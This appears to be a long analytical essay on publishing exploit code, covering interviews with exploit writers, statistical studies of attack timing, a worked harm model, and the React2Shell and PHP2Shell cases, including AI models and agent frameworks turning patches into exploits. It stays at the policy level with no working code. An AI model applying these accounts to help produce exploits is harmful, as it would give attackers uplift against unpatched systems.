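Most people who write exploits do not publish dozens of zero-days. *Oh, what people would do with my knife?*, by Al Alsadi, Kustosch and colleagues, reports interviews with 16 exploit writers about how they work and what they release. The researchers, most of them at Delft University of Technology, recruited through social media, mailing lists, conferences and referrals. Participants had to have written at least one proof of concept from start to finish. They came from five continents and included security testers, consultants and company founders. All were men, although the researchers had tried to recruit women.

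Most interviews lasted 45 minutes to an hour. The team checked many participants' claims against public records of flaws they had reported, and some participants demonstrated an exploit on screen. Where confidentiality agreements prevented this, the researchers had to judge whether the account was detailed and consistent. Two researchers independently sorted all the transcripts into themes. Their agreement was 0.857, where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

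The researchers organised the results with expectancy-value theory, which holds that people take on a task if they expect to succeed and think the result is worthwhile. Interviews 13 to 16 produced hardly any new themes, which the researchers take as a sign that they had done enough. More interviews with similar people would probably have added little. But recruiting through professional networks favours people who are willing to talk, and some participants may have wanted to appear more responsible or skilled than they were. Exploit authors who sell to criminals or publish in anger are probably missing.

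The title comes from a participant who compared an exploit to a knife, which one person uses to feed a family and another to kill. He thought the tool was neither good nor bad. Al Alsadi and colleagues see this as shifting responsibility to the user, which helps exploit authors carry on despite the risk of misuse. Gordon's virus writers had said much the same about people who downloaded their viruses. They were mostly hobbyists, while the men in this study largely worked in security.

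The comparison with a knife leaves out uplift. Knives are easy to get, so one more hardly changes what a murderer can do, but a new exploit may be the only one that works. Some participants found the argument insufficient. One said it was irresponsible to give weapons to people who could not handle them. Another had helped write a complete exploit that reached the wrong people and affected several organisations, and he later distanced himself from such work.

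Many participants enjoyed writing exploits. One said that "the most fun is to write a weaponized Proof of Concept", and his ideal was a program that took over a computer as soon as someone entered that computer's address. Another admitted that ego played a part, since working code proves that its author understands the flaw. The qualities they admired, such as reliability and automation, make an exploit more useful to both security testers and criminals. Some also used AI to get started, and the researchers think this encourages exploit writers to attempt more ambitious work.

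But people can enjoy writing an exploit without publishing it. The participant who most enjoyed weaponised code said he kept it private for perhaps a year or two, until everything was fixed. Another gave users a few months to install the patch before publishing. A third pointed out that even this delay doesn't protect everyone, because some people never install the patch.

Vendors could change these decisions. One participant recalled reporting a flaw to Microsoft, getting no useful response, and putting his code on the web. He said a patch arrived three days later, though Microsoft may already have had it ready. A maker of smart lights told another participant that it was not interested and he should go away. Bad experiences could also make people share less. One participant rarely gave vendors his real code because he had heard of submissions appearing online a few days later.

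The participant with the smart lights advised against mentioning a 90-day deadline in a first message, because it sounds hostile and makes a letter from the company's lawyers more likely. Project Zero's results with deadlines suggest the opposite, but Google can afford a legal dispute and an individual usually can't. His worry also gives some support to the argument in Lawfare about Microsoft's threatening language.

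Al Alsadi and colleagues call vendors' responsiveness the main influence on disclosure. It mattered to some of the 16 people they interviewed, but the sample is too small to rank it above legal risk, conscience or the wish for recognition. One participant had sold exploits when he was younger and once kept a Facebook flaw secret for about two months because it was useful to him. He later became interested in reporting flaws publicly, partly because he hoped it might lead to a job.

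The researchers recommend that vendors acknowledge every report within 48 hours and give credit to people who write exploits responsibly, and that governments protect good-faith research from prosecution. These measures might have led the participant whom Microsoft ignored to delay publishing. They would probably have made no difference to Naceri, who was angry about losing his job, or to bikini, who never wrote to the maintainers.

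## What studies of thousands of vulnerabilities measure

Most of the exploits described so far became famous because something went wrong. Hardly anyone writes the history of an exploit that attackers ignored, so the famous cases make publication look more harmful than it usually is. Several research groups have counted attacks and patches across hundreds or thousands of vulnerabilities. They mostly agree that attacks come sooner when more information is public, but disagree about whether the total number of attacks rises and whether defenders also react sooner.

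### How many vulnerabilities get a public exploit

Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 vulnerabilities and found that only 3,164, or about 4 per cent, had a public exploit at any point in six years. Those exploits usually came out quickly, with a median delay of two days, though some came so late that the mean was 91 days.

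Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) found exploit code for 6.5 per cent of almost 60,000 vulnerabilities from 2017 to 2020. Kenna sells vulnerability management, which helps companies decide which flaws to fix first. It paid for the study, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, did the analysis. Attackers had used 3.7 per cent of the vulnerabilities, and 1.3 per cent had both public code and known attacks. So attackers used one in five of the vulnerabilities with public code, but only about one in 39 of the others. Even so, roughly two thirds of the vulnerabilities they attacked had no known public code, and some flaws are so simple that an attacker doesn't need any.

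Counting exploits is getting harder because many repositories that claim to contain one do not. VulnCheck, a company that sells exploit data, reviews thousands of these repositories a year. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the company's researchers had recently accepted about 51 per cent of GitHub repositories as real, but only about 45 per cent in 2026 up to mid-August. The most common reason for rejection is that a repository contains no exploit code, only something like a summary or a program that checks for the flaw. The next most common is AI-generated code that does not work. These fakes tend to appear for famous flaws, and Peterson's examples include one for libssh2, which Exploitarium also targeted.

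Other repositories attack whoever runs them. *SecurePoC* (El Yadmani, The and Gadyatskaya, 2025) examined 20,423 different GitHub repositories and estimated that 508 of them (2.5 per cent) were probably malicious in this way. A study that treats every repository as a working exploit will therefore overcount exploits, especially for the well-known flaws that attackers would have wanted to exploit anyway.

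### Exploits that come out before the patch

Kenna and Cyentia studied what happens when exploit code comes out before the patch. They used scans of 13 million computers and other assets at nearly 500 organisations, and attack data from several sources, including Fortinet, which makes network security equipment. When the code came first, attacks occurred an average of 98 days earlier than when the patch came first.

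The 98 days is the average gap between two attack timelines, and it depends on how long the researchers watched. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020), which covered 473 exploited vulnerabilities, put it at 47 days. The later report explains that the timelines keep moving apart, so a longer study gives a bigger number. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* described the 98 days as more than three months in which attackers exploit more machines than defenders can fix, but the study did not measure that.

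A more serious problem is that the researchers counted days from the release of the patch. Suppose attackers start using each of two flaws 30 days after it becomes public. One vendor releases a patch the day its flaw becomes public, and the other takes 100 days. The attacks then start 30 days after the first patch but 70 days before the second, a difference of 100 days, even though the attackers were equally fast. An exploit is more likely to appear before the patch when the vendor is slow, so some of the 98 days may reflect slow vendors rather than fast attackers.

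Kenna found no sign that publishing exploit code before a patch made owners fix flaws faster. They took an average of 63 days when the code came first and 53 days when the patch did. SC Media's *Publishing exploits early doesn't encourage patching or help defense, data shows* reports that after three months they had fixed 46.3 per cent of systems in the first case and 49.1 per cent in the second. These figures are measured from when the flaw became public, so owners in the first group may have had to wait for a patch. Kenna's 2020 study did report slower fixes even after the patch was out, but the evidence that early exploits slow patching is still thin.

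The maker of the software mattered far more. Organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products, and about 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP.

Kenna also considered whether published code merely helps defenders notice attacks that were already happening. Like virus scanners, network security equipment relies on signatures, which analysts can write from a public exploit. But signatures took a median of 27 days when the exploit came before the patch, compared with four days when the patch came first, so faster detection is an unlikely explanation for the earlier attacks.

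Kenna's other argument on this point is weaker. It reasoned that if attacks had been going on unnoticed, many should have shown up as soon as a signature was in use, and the first day accounted for less than 0.2 per cent of all attack activity. But the study followed attacks for two years, and a steady stream would put only about 0.14 per cent of them on any one day. We would expect a figure this low if the attacks had been going on all along.

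Kenna calculates the "defender advantage" in the report's subtitle from two curves. One shows the percentage of vulnerabilities that organisations have fixed by a given date, and the other shows the percentage of all recorded attack activity that has happened by then. Defenders are ahead while the first curve is higher, and the overall score is the difference between the areas under the two curves. Quick patching and late attacks both improve the score, but the number of attacks does not affect it, so a flaw that attracts ten attacks scores the same as one that attracts ten million if the timing is the same. The result also changed a good deal between editions. Kenna had attackers ahead for about nine of 15 months in the 2020 edition, and defenders ahead for the full two years in the 2021 edition.

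### What happens when a flaw becomes public

Academic studies have mostly looked at disclosure of any kind, with or without exploit code. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used 14 honeypots like the ones that later recorded the BlueKeep attacks. They recorded all traffic to these machines during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, then searched the recordings for attacks on 328 vulnerabilities chosen at random from a public database. The vulnerabilities that were still secret at the time of the recordings served as a control group.

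When a vulnerability became public, attacks on it rose by 0.74 per computer per day compared with vulnerabilities that stayed secret. This figure is the average of eight comparisons between consecutive periods, and three of them account for nearly all of the increase. In the other five, the difference was small and sometimes negative. A second method, which followed each vulnerability over time and adjusted for the period and the honeypots' location, gave an increase of only 0.11. Attackers targeted just 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities, so a few popular ones could easily change the result.

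Arora and colleagues also found signs that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after disclosure when there was no patch, but 16 days after when a patch was released at the same time. That fits what Robert Graham and his colleague did with the Blaster patch. Whether patches reduced attacks overall is less clear. In the simple comparison, a patch for an already public flaw cut attacks by 0.48 a day, but the second method showed a rise of 0.17.

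Disclosure seems to make vendors release patches sooner. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security website. Once a flaw was public, a vendor that had not yet patched it was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day. This is good evidence for Schneier's argument that publicity makes vendors act, though only for flaws that have no patch yet.

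Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra studied security alerts from 960 firms, all clients of one American security company. They compared flaws disclosed to everyone at once with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013) found that attacks spread sooner after immediate disclosure and reached slightly more firms, but that the total volume of attacks was slightly lower. Their fuller analysis of 2.4 billion alerts, published in 2015, found about the same total volume for both kinds of disclosure, but attacks started and ended sooner after immediate disclosure. This effect was stronger when many other vulnerabilities were coming out.

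In the LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Mitra and Ransbotham argued that attackers give up when an attack stops working. They therefore took the earlier end of attacks under full disclosure as a sign that it had also made defenders act sooner, and they declined to conclude that limited disclosure was better.

The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Kenna's. Kenna counted only fixes, but a firm can block an attack at its firewall without installing the patch. The firms Ransbotham and Mitra studied were also paying a security company to watch their networks, so they may have responded faster than most. Or the attackers may have moved on to newer flaws for reasons unrelated to defence. We can't tell from alerts alone which explanation is right.

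Paid reporting programmes such as the Zero Day Initiative seem to work well. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey examined two years of alerts and found that flaws sold through such programmes attracted fewer attacks, and that those attacks spread less widely. Critics had worried that details would leak to attackers. Some of these programmes use the flaws they buy to build protection for their own customers, which may explain part of the difference.

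All these studies tend to miss attacks that nobody knew about at the time. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for such attacks in Symantec's records of the programs that customers had downloaded on 11 million computers, which included programs that nobody suspected at the time. They took malicious files that antivirus software had since linked to particular vulnerabilities, and searched the records for copies downloaded before each vulnerability became public.

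"Before We Knew It", a study of data from 11 million computers, found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known as zero-days. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest about 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by as much as 100,000 times.

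Both sides of the disclosure debate can use this result. Attackers had known about these flaws for months, so keeping quiet about them did not protect everyone. But there were usually few victims before disclosure, and attacks could increase greatly afterwards. The study does not isolate the effect of exploit code, because the announcement, the patch and the first captured samples of the attack often came out at around the same time. It also missed about eight known zero-days a year, including attacks through websites and others that left no program file to find. Part of the increase may come from criminals repackaging the same exploit in many files, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt this explains all of it.

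### How soon attacks begin in 2025 and 2026

Security companies now report that attacks often begin before a flaw is public. DeepStrike, a security testing company, has collected estimates from Mandiant, Google's incident response business. The average time from disclosure to the first attack was 32 days for flaws from 2021 and 2022 and five days for flaws from 2023. In Mandiant's 2026 report, the average was minus seven days, meaning the first attack came a week before disclosure.

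Secondary accounts disagree about what this last number means. DeepStrike takes it to mean that attacks come before the patch, while Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* says they come seven days before public disclosure. Either way, it is an average, and a few long secret campaigns like those Bilge and Dumitras found could pull it below zero. VulnCheck's figures are easier to interpret. Of the vulnerabilities first known to be attacked in 2025, attackers had used about 29 per cent on or before the day each entered the public catalogue.

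Google counted 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. That was 15 per cent more than in 2024 but within the range of the previous four years.

The most dramatic figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks 3,515 pairs of vulnerabilities and exploits. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that the site's median time from disclosure to first observed exploit fell from 771 days for 2018 to 84 days for 2021, six days for 2023 and four hours for 2024.

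Much of this fall could be an illusion if the clock groups flaws by the year they became public. Attackers have had many years to start using a flaw from 2018, and every late first attack raises that year's median. A flaw from 2024 that attackers will first use in 2028 is not in the data yet, so the recent years contain only the quick cases. Record-keeping has also changed, since CISA's list, one of the clock's sources, began only in late 2021. A fair comparison would track the flaws from every year for the same period after disclosure, for example by counting only attacks within 12 months. An illusion would help explain why the *SoK* survey found no such fall.

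These figures are also of little use for judging the effect of published exploits. The first attack usually comes from someone skilled, and a published exploit matters most to the less skilled attackers who follow. A researcher's code can't have caused a first attack that came before it was published, but it could still have helped those later attackers.

Data on that later wave is better for recent years. Patrick McDaniel and colleagues recorded internet scanning traffic for two years and worked out when attackers began exploiting each of 63 threats. They concluded that coordinated disclosure works less well across a wide range of vendors than earlier research suggested.

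### Why the correlation overstates the effect

Kenna found that, among vulnerabilities that attackers used, those with public exploit code attracted almost 15 times as much attack activity as those without, at six times as many organisations. For flaws that let an attacker run programs on a remote computer, the ratio of attack activity was nearly 30 to one. Kenna concluded that publishing exploits helps attackers more than defenders.

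But researchers and attackers favor the same vulnerabilities. A flaw that gives full control of a widely used server brings attention to the researcher who publishes it and money to the criminal who exploits it. Neither is interested in crashing an obscure program under rare conditions. So vulnerabilities with published exploit code would tend to be attacked more often even if no attacker ever used that code. Statisticians call this confounding, and an example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be.

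Suppose there are 100 attractive vulnerabilities and 1,000 dull ones, and that publication has no effect on which ones attackers use. Researchers publish exploits for half of the attractive ones and 5 per cent of the dull ones. Attackers use half of the attractive ones and 2 per cent of the dull ones, whether or not an exploit has been published. Of the 100 vulnerabilities with public code, 50 of each kind, attackers use 26. Of the 1,000 without public code, they use 44. The attack rate is 26 per cent with code and 4.4 per cent without, a sixfold difference that publication did not cause. The corresponding rates in Kenna's data are 20 per cent and 2.6 per cent. Numbers like Kenna's could therefore arise even if publication had no effect, although this does not show that the real effect is zero.

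BlueKeep shows how much code people publish for a famous flaw. El Yadmani and colleagues found more GitHub repositories for it than for any other flaw except Log4Shell, a notorious 2021 vulnerability in widely used logging software. Many of the BlueKeep repositories must have appeared after the flaw was already famous.

Causation can also run the other way, since people sometimes publish code because attacks have begun, as Jang did with ProxyLogon. A table of vulnerabilities would list that case as having both public code and heavy attacks, which would make publication look more dangerous than it is. Researchers also sometimes hold back the exploits they consider most dangerous, as several did at first with BlueKeep, and this would make publication look safer than it is. This second bias is probably smaller, because it affects few flaws and somebody usually publishes an exploit eventually.

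Kenna could have reduced confounding by comparing vulnerabilities in the same kind of product, with similar severity and a similar number of exposed machines. It took a step in that direction by reporting separate figures for flaws that let attackers run programs. The gap was no smaller among these flaws, which is some evidence that confounding doesn't explain all of it. But that category is very broad, and no list of factors will include everything that makes a flaw attractive to attackers.

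A randomised trial would be much better. An organisation that regularly releases exploits, such as Rapid7 or Project Zero, could randomly choose whether to publish each finished exploit one week or two months after the patch. Flaws that appeal to attackers would be about equally common in both groups, so any consistent difference in attacks or patching would come from the timing. The researchers would need to record all traffic and search it afterwards, as Arora and colleagues did, to include attacks without a signature. They would also need to track individual machines to see when each owner installed the patch. Since attackers ignore most vulnerabilities, the trial would need hundreds of exploits and would probably take years.

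People might object to an experiment that exposes users to attack, but a trial could stay within the wide range of publication schedules that researchers already use and consider acceptable. The next best evidence would come from changes in policy. In 2021 Project Zero began to give users an extra 30 days to install patches before it released full details. Someone could compare attacks on the flaws it reported before and after that change with attacks on similar flaws reported by others.

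### A worked example

Even a perfect trial would measure the average effect of publication across many vulnerabilities. The effect in a single case depends on what attackers would have done without the publication, and a small model with invented numbers shows how much.

Take a flaw for which the vendor releases a patch on day 0. On any given day, the harm is the number of attackers who have a working exploit, multiplied by the share of vulnerable machines that are still unpatched. The total harm is the sum over all days:

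Total harm = sum over days of (capable attackers × share unpatched)

Suppose nobody publishes an exploit. Five skilled attackers have one from the start, and by day 30 others have worked it out from the patch, bringing the total to 50. The unpatched share halves every 30 days. If it falls smoothly, the daily shares add up to about 21.6 over the first 30 days and another 21.6 over all later days. With 5 attackers in the first period and 50 in the second, the total harm is 5 × 21.6 + 50 × 21.6, or about 1,190.

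Now suppose a researcher publishes a working exploit on day 3, so all 50 attackers have it from then on. If the news frightens owners into patching faster, the unpatched share might halve every 20 days instead.

| Case | 50 attackers from | Unpatched share halves every | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not published | Day 30 | 30 days | 1,190 |
| Published, faster patching | Day 3 | 20 days | 1,314 |
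| Published, no faster patching | Day 3 | 30 days | 2,034 |
| Not published, but attackers work it out anyway | Day 3 | 30 days | 2,034 |

If attackers would otherwise have needed until day 30, publication raises the harm by about 10 per cent, even though owners patch much faster. If owners don't patch any faster, it raises the harm by 71 per cent. Publication would have to make the unpatched share halve about every 18 days to leave the harm unchanged.

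If attackers would have worked out the exploit by day 3 anyway, the same publication cuts the harm by about a third, from 2,034 to 1,314, provided it speeds up patching. If owners patch at the same speed as before, publication has no effect, because attackers gain nothing from it. In this situation, publication can do harm only if it slows patching.

Whether publication reduces harm therefore depends on when we assume the other 45 attackers would have got an exploit on their own. With the faster patching in the table, publication reduces harm if that date is before about day 25 and increases it if the date is later. If Kenna is right that exploits do not speed up patching, publication cannot reduce harm in this model, and it avoids increasing harm only if attackers would have had the exploit just as soon without it.

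The model treats all attackers as equally dangerous, although the skilled five might do more damage than the other 45 together. It also leaves out the detection rules that defenders write from published exploits. And because the patch exists from day 0, the model leaves out the benefit of publication with the best statistical support, which is that it makes vendors release patches.

None of the studies measured when attackers would have written a working exploit without help. Most criminals would probably have needed months after the patch for BlueKeep, but probably days for ProxyLogon. That time is likely to shrink as AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits faster.

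## React2Shell and PHP2Shell: attacks when AI can work from a patch

Withholding exploit code slows attackers only if they can't easily write their own. In 2003 an expert could turn the patch for the Blaster flaw into a rough exploit in an afternoon, but few people had the skill. By November 2026 a freely available AI model could do similar work for about $25. Attacks on two flaws in web software, React2Shell in December 2025 and PHP2Shell in October 2026, give some idea of how much this has changed so far.

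### React2Shell

React2Shell was a vulnerability in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. It let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. The developers announced it and released patches on 3 December 2025. Amazon reported that groups it linked to China attempted attacks within hours. Much of the exploit code posted on the first day was fake or did not work, but Amazon saw attackers trying some of it. A working public exploit followed on 4 December.

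Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at Rapid7, puts more weight on the published code. In SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, he writes that attackers exploited a public proof of concept and that more than 50 organisations were targeted within hours. That can't be true of the first attackers, because nobody had yet published a working exploit. But people who try broken code from the internet presumably have nothing better, so the working exploit must have helped them. Some attackers therefore needed the published code, though others may not have. Withholding it might not have gained defenders much time, since outsiders had built a working exploit within about a day.

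### How researchers found PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell refers to two related flaws in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites. Under the right conditions, they too let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) describes how a PHP developer found the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024 while repairing something else. The security team suspected the flaw might be exploitable but found no way to exploit it. Every repair they considered had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The team made decisions by consensus and could not agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

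On 30 July 2026 the security company Calif began an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme for open-source software. Twelve days later one of its researchers reported a way to exploit a flaw in PHP. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem to PHP that day. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August.

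The repair then became the Foundation's top priority, and the patches came out 71 days after Calif's report. A private demonstration had achieved what Schneier expected only from public pressure. But he had in mind vendors who were protecting their reputations, whereas PHP's developers were short-staffed and had lacked proof that the flaw was urgent.

In *PHP2Shell*, Constantin (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that frontier AI found the flaws before attackers did. As far as anyone knows, AI did find a usable attack before attackers, though a person had noticed the underlying problem two years earlier. The claim is less reassuring than it sounds because Calif, OpenAI and Wiz all found the same problem within two weeks, and attackers with similar models might have found it too. Calif and OpenAI were working in the same programme, so their discoveries were not really separate, but Wiz's seems to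 have been independent.

### The leak

OpenAI led a coalition of PHP's maintainers, researchers and security companies that prepared in secret for the patches' release on 22 October. Two days before that date, the flaws' official catalogue numbers began circulating online. PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026) describes how the maintainers released the patches a day early, one of them working on four hours' sleep.

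Records from several companies' decoy servers show that the secrecy gave little protection by then. The times below come from the PHP Foundation, from *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report by the small security company OffSeq, and from Amazon's statement, as quoted in *PHP2Shell* (2026), a post on Tsai's programming blog.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 October | Someone tries to exploit PHP2Shell on an Amazon decoy |
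| 20 October, about 15:00 | The catalogue numbers begin circulating |
| 20 October, 21:57 | OffSeq's decoys receive their first request resembling an attack |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | The earliest of several exploits that Amazon found that day |
| 21 October, 02:00 to 08:00 | Several attackers, apparently unconnected, try Amazon's decoys |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |

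The attempt on 17 October came three days before the numbers began circulating. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone in the coalition may have leaked it, or the attacker may have found it independently. The exploits of 21 October appeared about eleven hours after the numbers began circulating. Their makers may have had leaked details, or set AI agents to look for a flaw once they knew there was one. Amazon was unsure whether any of the early attempts would have worked on a real server.

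As a precaution, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and many others temporarily limited access to their websites, and governments across Europe took servers offline. The web hosting company DreamHost installed the patches across its whole network.

### Many attempts and few known victims

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported that mass activity began soon after the release. Nearly all of it seems to have failed. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) reported that the company's sensors had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses by 28 October. Two had succeeded, both from one address on the last day. The true success rate may be higher than one in 100,000, because an attack can succeed only on a sensor running vulnerable software.

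Decoys run by Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity recorded the first confirmed successful attacks, 35 in all. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* notes that he had deliberately set up his server to favour the attacker. The same article reports that, as of 26 October, there were no public reports of a confirmed break-in at a real organisation, and that the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency because it could not confirm how the intruders had got in.

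Two days later there were real victims. Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls, with targets in four countries. Dream, the company that seems to have uncovered the campaign, counted 25 servers and thought the attackers had used AI. The attackers had combined PHP2Shell with a second exploit to take full control of each machine. The damage was still far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of back doors that followed ProxyLogon.

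### Why the outcome was milder than people feared

In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether October was a real emergency or the security industry overreacted. The answer depends on why so few attacks succeeded.

The most likely reason is that the flaw was hard to exploit reliably. According to a summary quoted on Tsai's blog, the computer scientist Steve Bagley explained that the attack needs several requests to reach the same slot on the server. That is easy on a test machine with no other visitors, but on a busy website other people's requests keep changing the order. This would explain why Karimi's favourable server was compromised 35 times while other decoys rarely were. It may also explain the firewalls, since their web pages get few visitors and firewalls of the same model usually have the same setup.

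But the security company Trail of Bits overcame this obstacle and built an exploit that its chief executive, Dan Guido, called "production-grade". He said it worked on two common types of server with normal settings, while other people were using them. Trail of Bits did not release it. Some of Wiz's partners also had private exploits that worked on a variety of targets, but in late October Wiz knew of no public exploit that worked generally.

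A skilled team could therefore do what most of the people behind hundreds of thousands of attempts could not, even though those people could also use AI. This is the best recent evidence that withholding exploit code still protects people. If Trail of Bits had published its exploit on 22 October, many of those attackers would probably have used it the same day. The case resembles BlueKeep in this respect.

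Quick patching is a weaker explanation for the lack of a mass attack. The PHP project released updates for four versions, and OffSeq lists source code fixes for three older ones, but the flaws also affect much older versions. Many servers run outdated versions, and their owners had no simple update to install. If patching had been all that prevented a mass attack, attackers should have taken over many of these servers, but nobody had reported that by late October.

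The coalition's other preparations may have helped more. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, and other companies had prepared protections before the release. Filters that block suspicious requests can shield a server even if its owner does nothing. Comparing outdated servers with and without such filters could show how much the filters helped. If attackers rarely got into either group, the difficulty of the attack probably protected them.

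Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed, and a government or company may not disclose an attack for months.

The emergency response was still reasonable. On 20 October hardly anyone outside the coalition could have known how difficult the attack was, and a day offline harms most websites far less than a break-in. The danger also continued after the release. Two days later someone disclosed another PHP flaw that could let attackers run code, and Arghire (2026), in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, reported that the fix was due on 19 November, almost four weeks after the disclosure. PHP patched seven critical flaws that day, and one of the patches completed the repair of PHP2Shell, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

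### Exploits from rumours and patches

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported in August 2026 that an attacker may not need a patch. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that his AI agents found an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public patch.

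This is one case, and Madhavapeddy is an expert who could direct the agents and recognise a correct answer. An attacker who heard the same rumour might have wasted days on false leads. Still, the case weakens Project Zero's argument that attackers learn almost nothing from news of an unspecified flaw in Android. Such news is more useful if an agent can easily search everything it might refer to, and a rumour about one component of a small project leaves much less to search than one about Android.

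The evidence on patches covers many more flaws but comes from a company with something to sell. Anyday Security's *"No Public PoC" Is Dead* (2026) describes a test on hundreds of patched vulnerabilities in Chrome, Firefox, Windows and the Linux kernel. Anyday gave GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can download and run, only the public advisory and the patch for each one. The model produced at least a repeatable crash for more than 200 of them. Of its working exploits, 80 per cent were for flaws with no public exploit it could have copied. The median cost was $25.42, and the cheapest exploit cost $6.36.

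Anyday does not report how many of the 200 were complete exploits, and getting from a crash to control of a machine can take much more work. It also does not report whether the median includes the cost of failed attempts. Most vulnerabilities never get a public exploit, so the 80 per cent figure is less striking than it looks. It matters mainly because it shows that the model was not just copying.

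One of Anyday's examples, a Linux flaw, shows another limit. The flaw had a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because it could be attacked over a network. For $48.65, the model produced an exploit that gave full control to someone who already had access to the computer. That is a serious result and would help an intruder who had stolen a password, but the model did not produce the network attack on which the score was based. PHP2Shell suggests that it can still be hard to turn an exploit that works in a laboratory into one that works on strangers' servers.

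Even with these reservations, the test shows that an attacker with a modest budget can often get a good start on an exploit from the patch alone. In the worked example with invented numbers, most attackers would then have an exploit sooner, so publishing one would do less harm.

Attackers have begun to work this way. In November 2026 Google reported that it had found an AI framework built to analyse security patches and generate exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers had used such a framework against real targets, and that both government-backed groups and criminals were adopting systems in which several AI agents work together. A framework of this kind could matter more than a better model. Anyday's staff had to build the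 software that ran GLM-5.3 and checked its results, but once somebody packages such software for criminals, a buyer needs much less skill, as with the Mutation Engine.

### Publish the code, or hide more of the process

McKee concludes from this that researchers should go on publishing exploit code, because capable attackers, by which he mainly means state-backed groups, will build their own whenever a flaw is valuable enough. Defenders need public code to test whether their equipment would detect an attack, and they can use AI to write detection rules from it in seconds. He concedes that publication makes attacks more likely and helps script kiddies, but he considers script kiddies less dangerous than skilled attackers whose methods nobody else has seen.

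Cheap AI-written exploits support McKee's premise but weaken his conclusion. If an attacker can get an exploit from a patch for $25, so can a security software company, which no longer has to wait for a researcher to publish one. Publication then matters less to both attackers and defenders. It matters most for flaws like PHP2Shell, which cheap methods can't yet exploit reliably and for which a complete public exploit would give less capable attackers the most uplift.

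As a compromise, Anyday tells everyone whether AI could exploit a given vulnerability, but gives the exploit only to defenders whose identity it has checked. This would meet most of McKee's need for testing. But attackers can also use the free verdict to decide which patches are worth spending $25 on.

The opposite conclusion is that maintainers should reveal less before a patch is ready and get it to users sooner. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Madhavapeddy's argument that embargoes, periods when everyone who knows of a flaw keeps quiet, now work less well. A reader of Schneier's blog lists Madhavapeddy's proposals as developing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously, and having large network companies block attacks while users update. Madhavapeddy worries about attackers who watch open-source projects for clues before a patch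 exists. These attackers don't need as much skill as the state-backed groups McKee discusses if their agents do the searching.

Open-source projects find secrecy especially difficult because they normally discuss and test changes in public. Shorter embargoes also require someone to handle reports and fixes faster. PHP's security team had already dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unrepeatable reports since July, many of them presumably generated by the same AI tools that found the real flaws. A 30-day deadline like the one Anthropic plans for serious flaws would have expired on 10 September, almost six weeks before the PHP patches were ready.

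OpenAI's plan for future cases tries to control who learns what. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to protect others, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
3. Governments join the response.
4. The maintainers inform more companies.
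5. After the release, everyone helps users install the patch.

The maintainers decide who is told first, and each organisation gets only the information its job requires, which can include a working exploit. OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and the events of October support this. Every company that joined could protect its own customers but was also another possible source of a leak. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to balance this protection against the risk of leaks and on how long embargoes should last.

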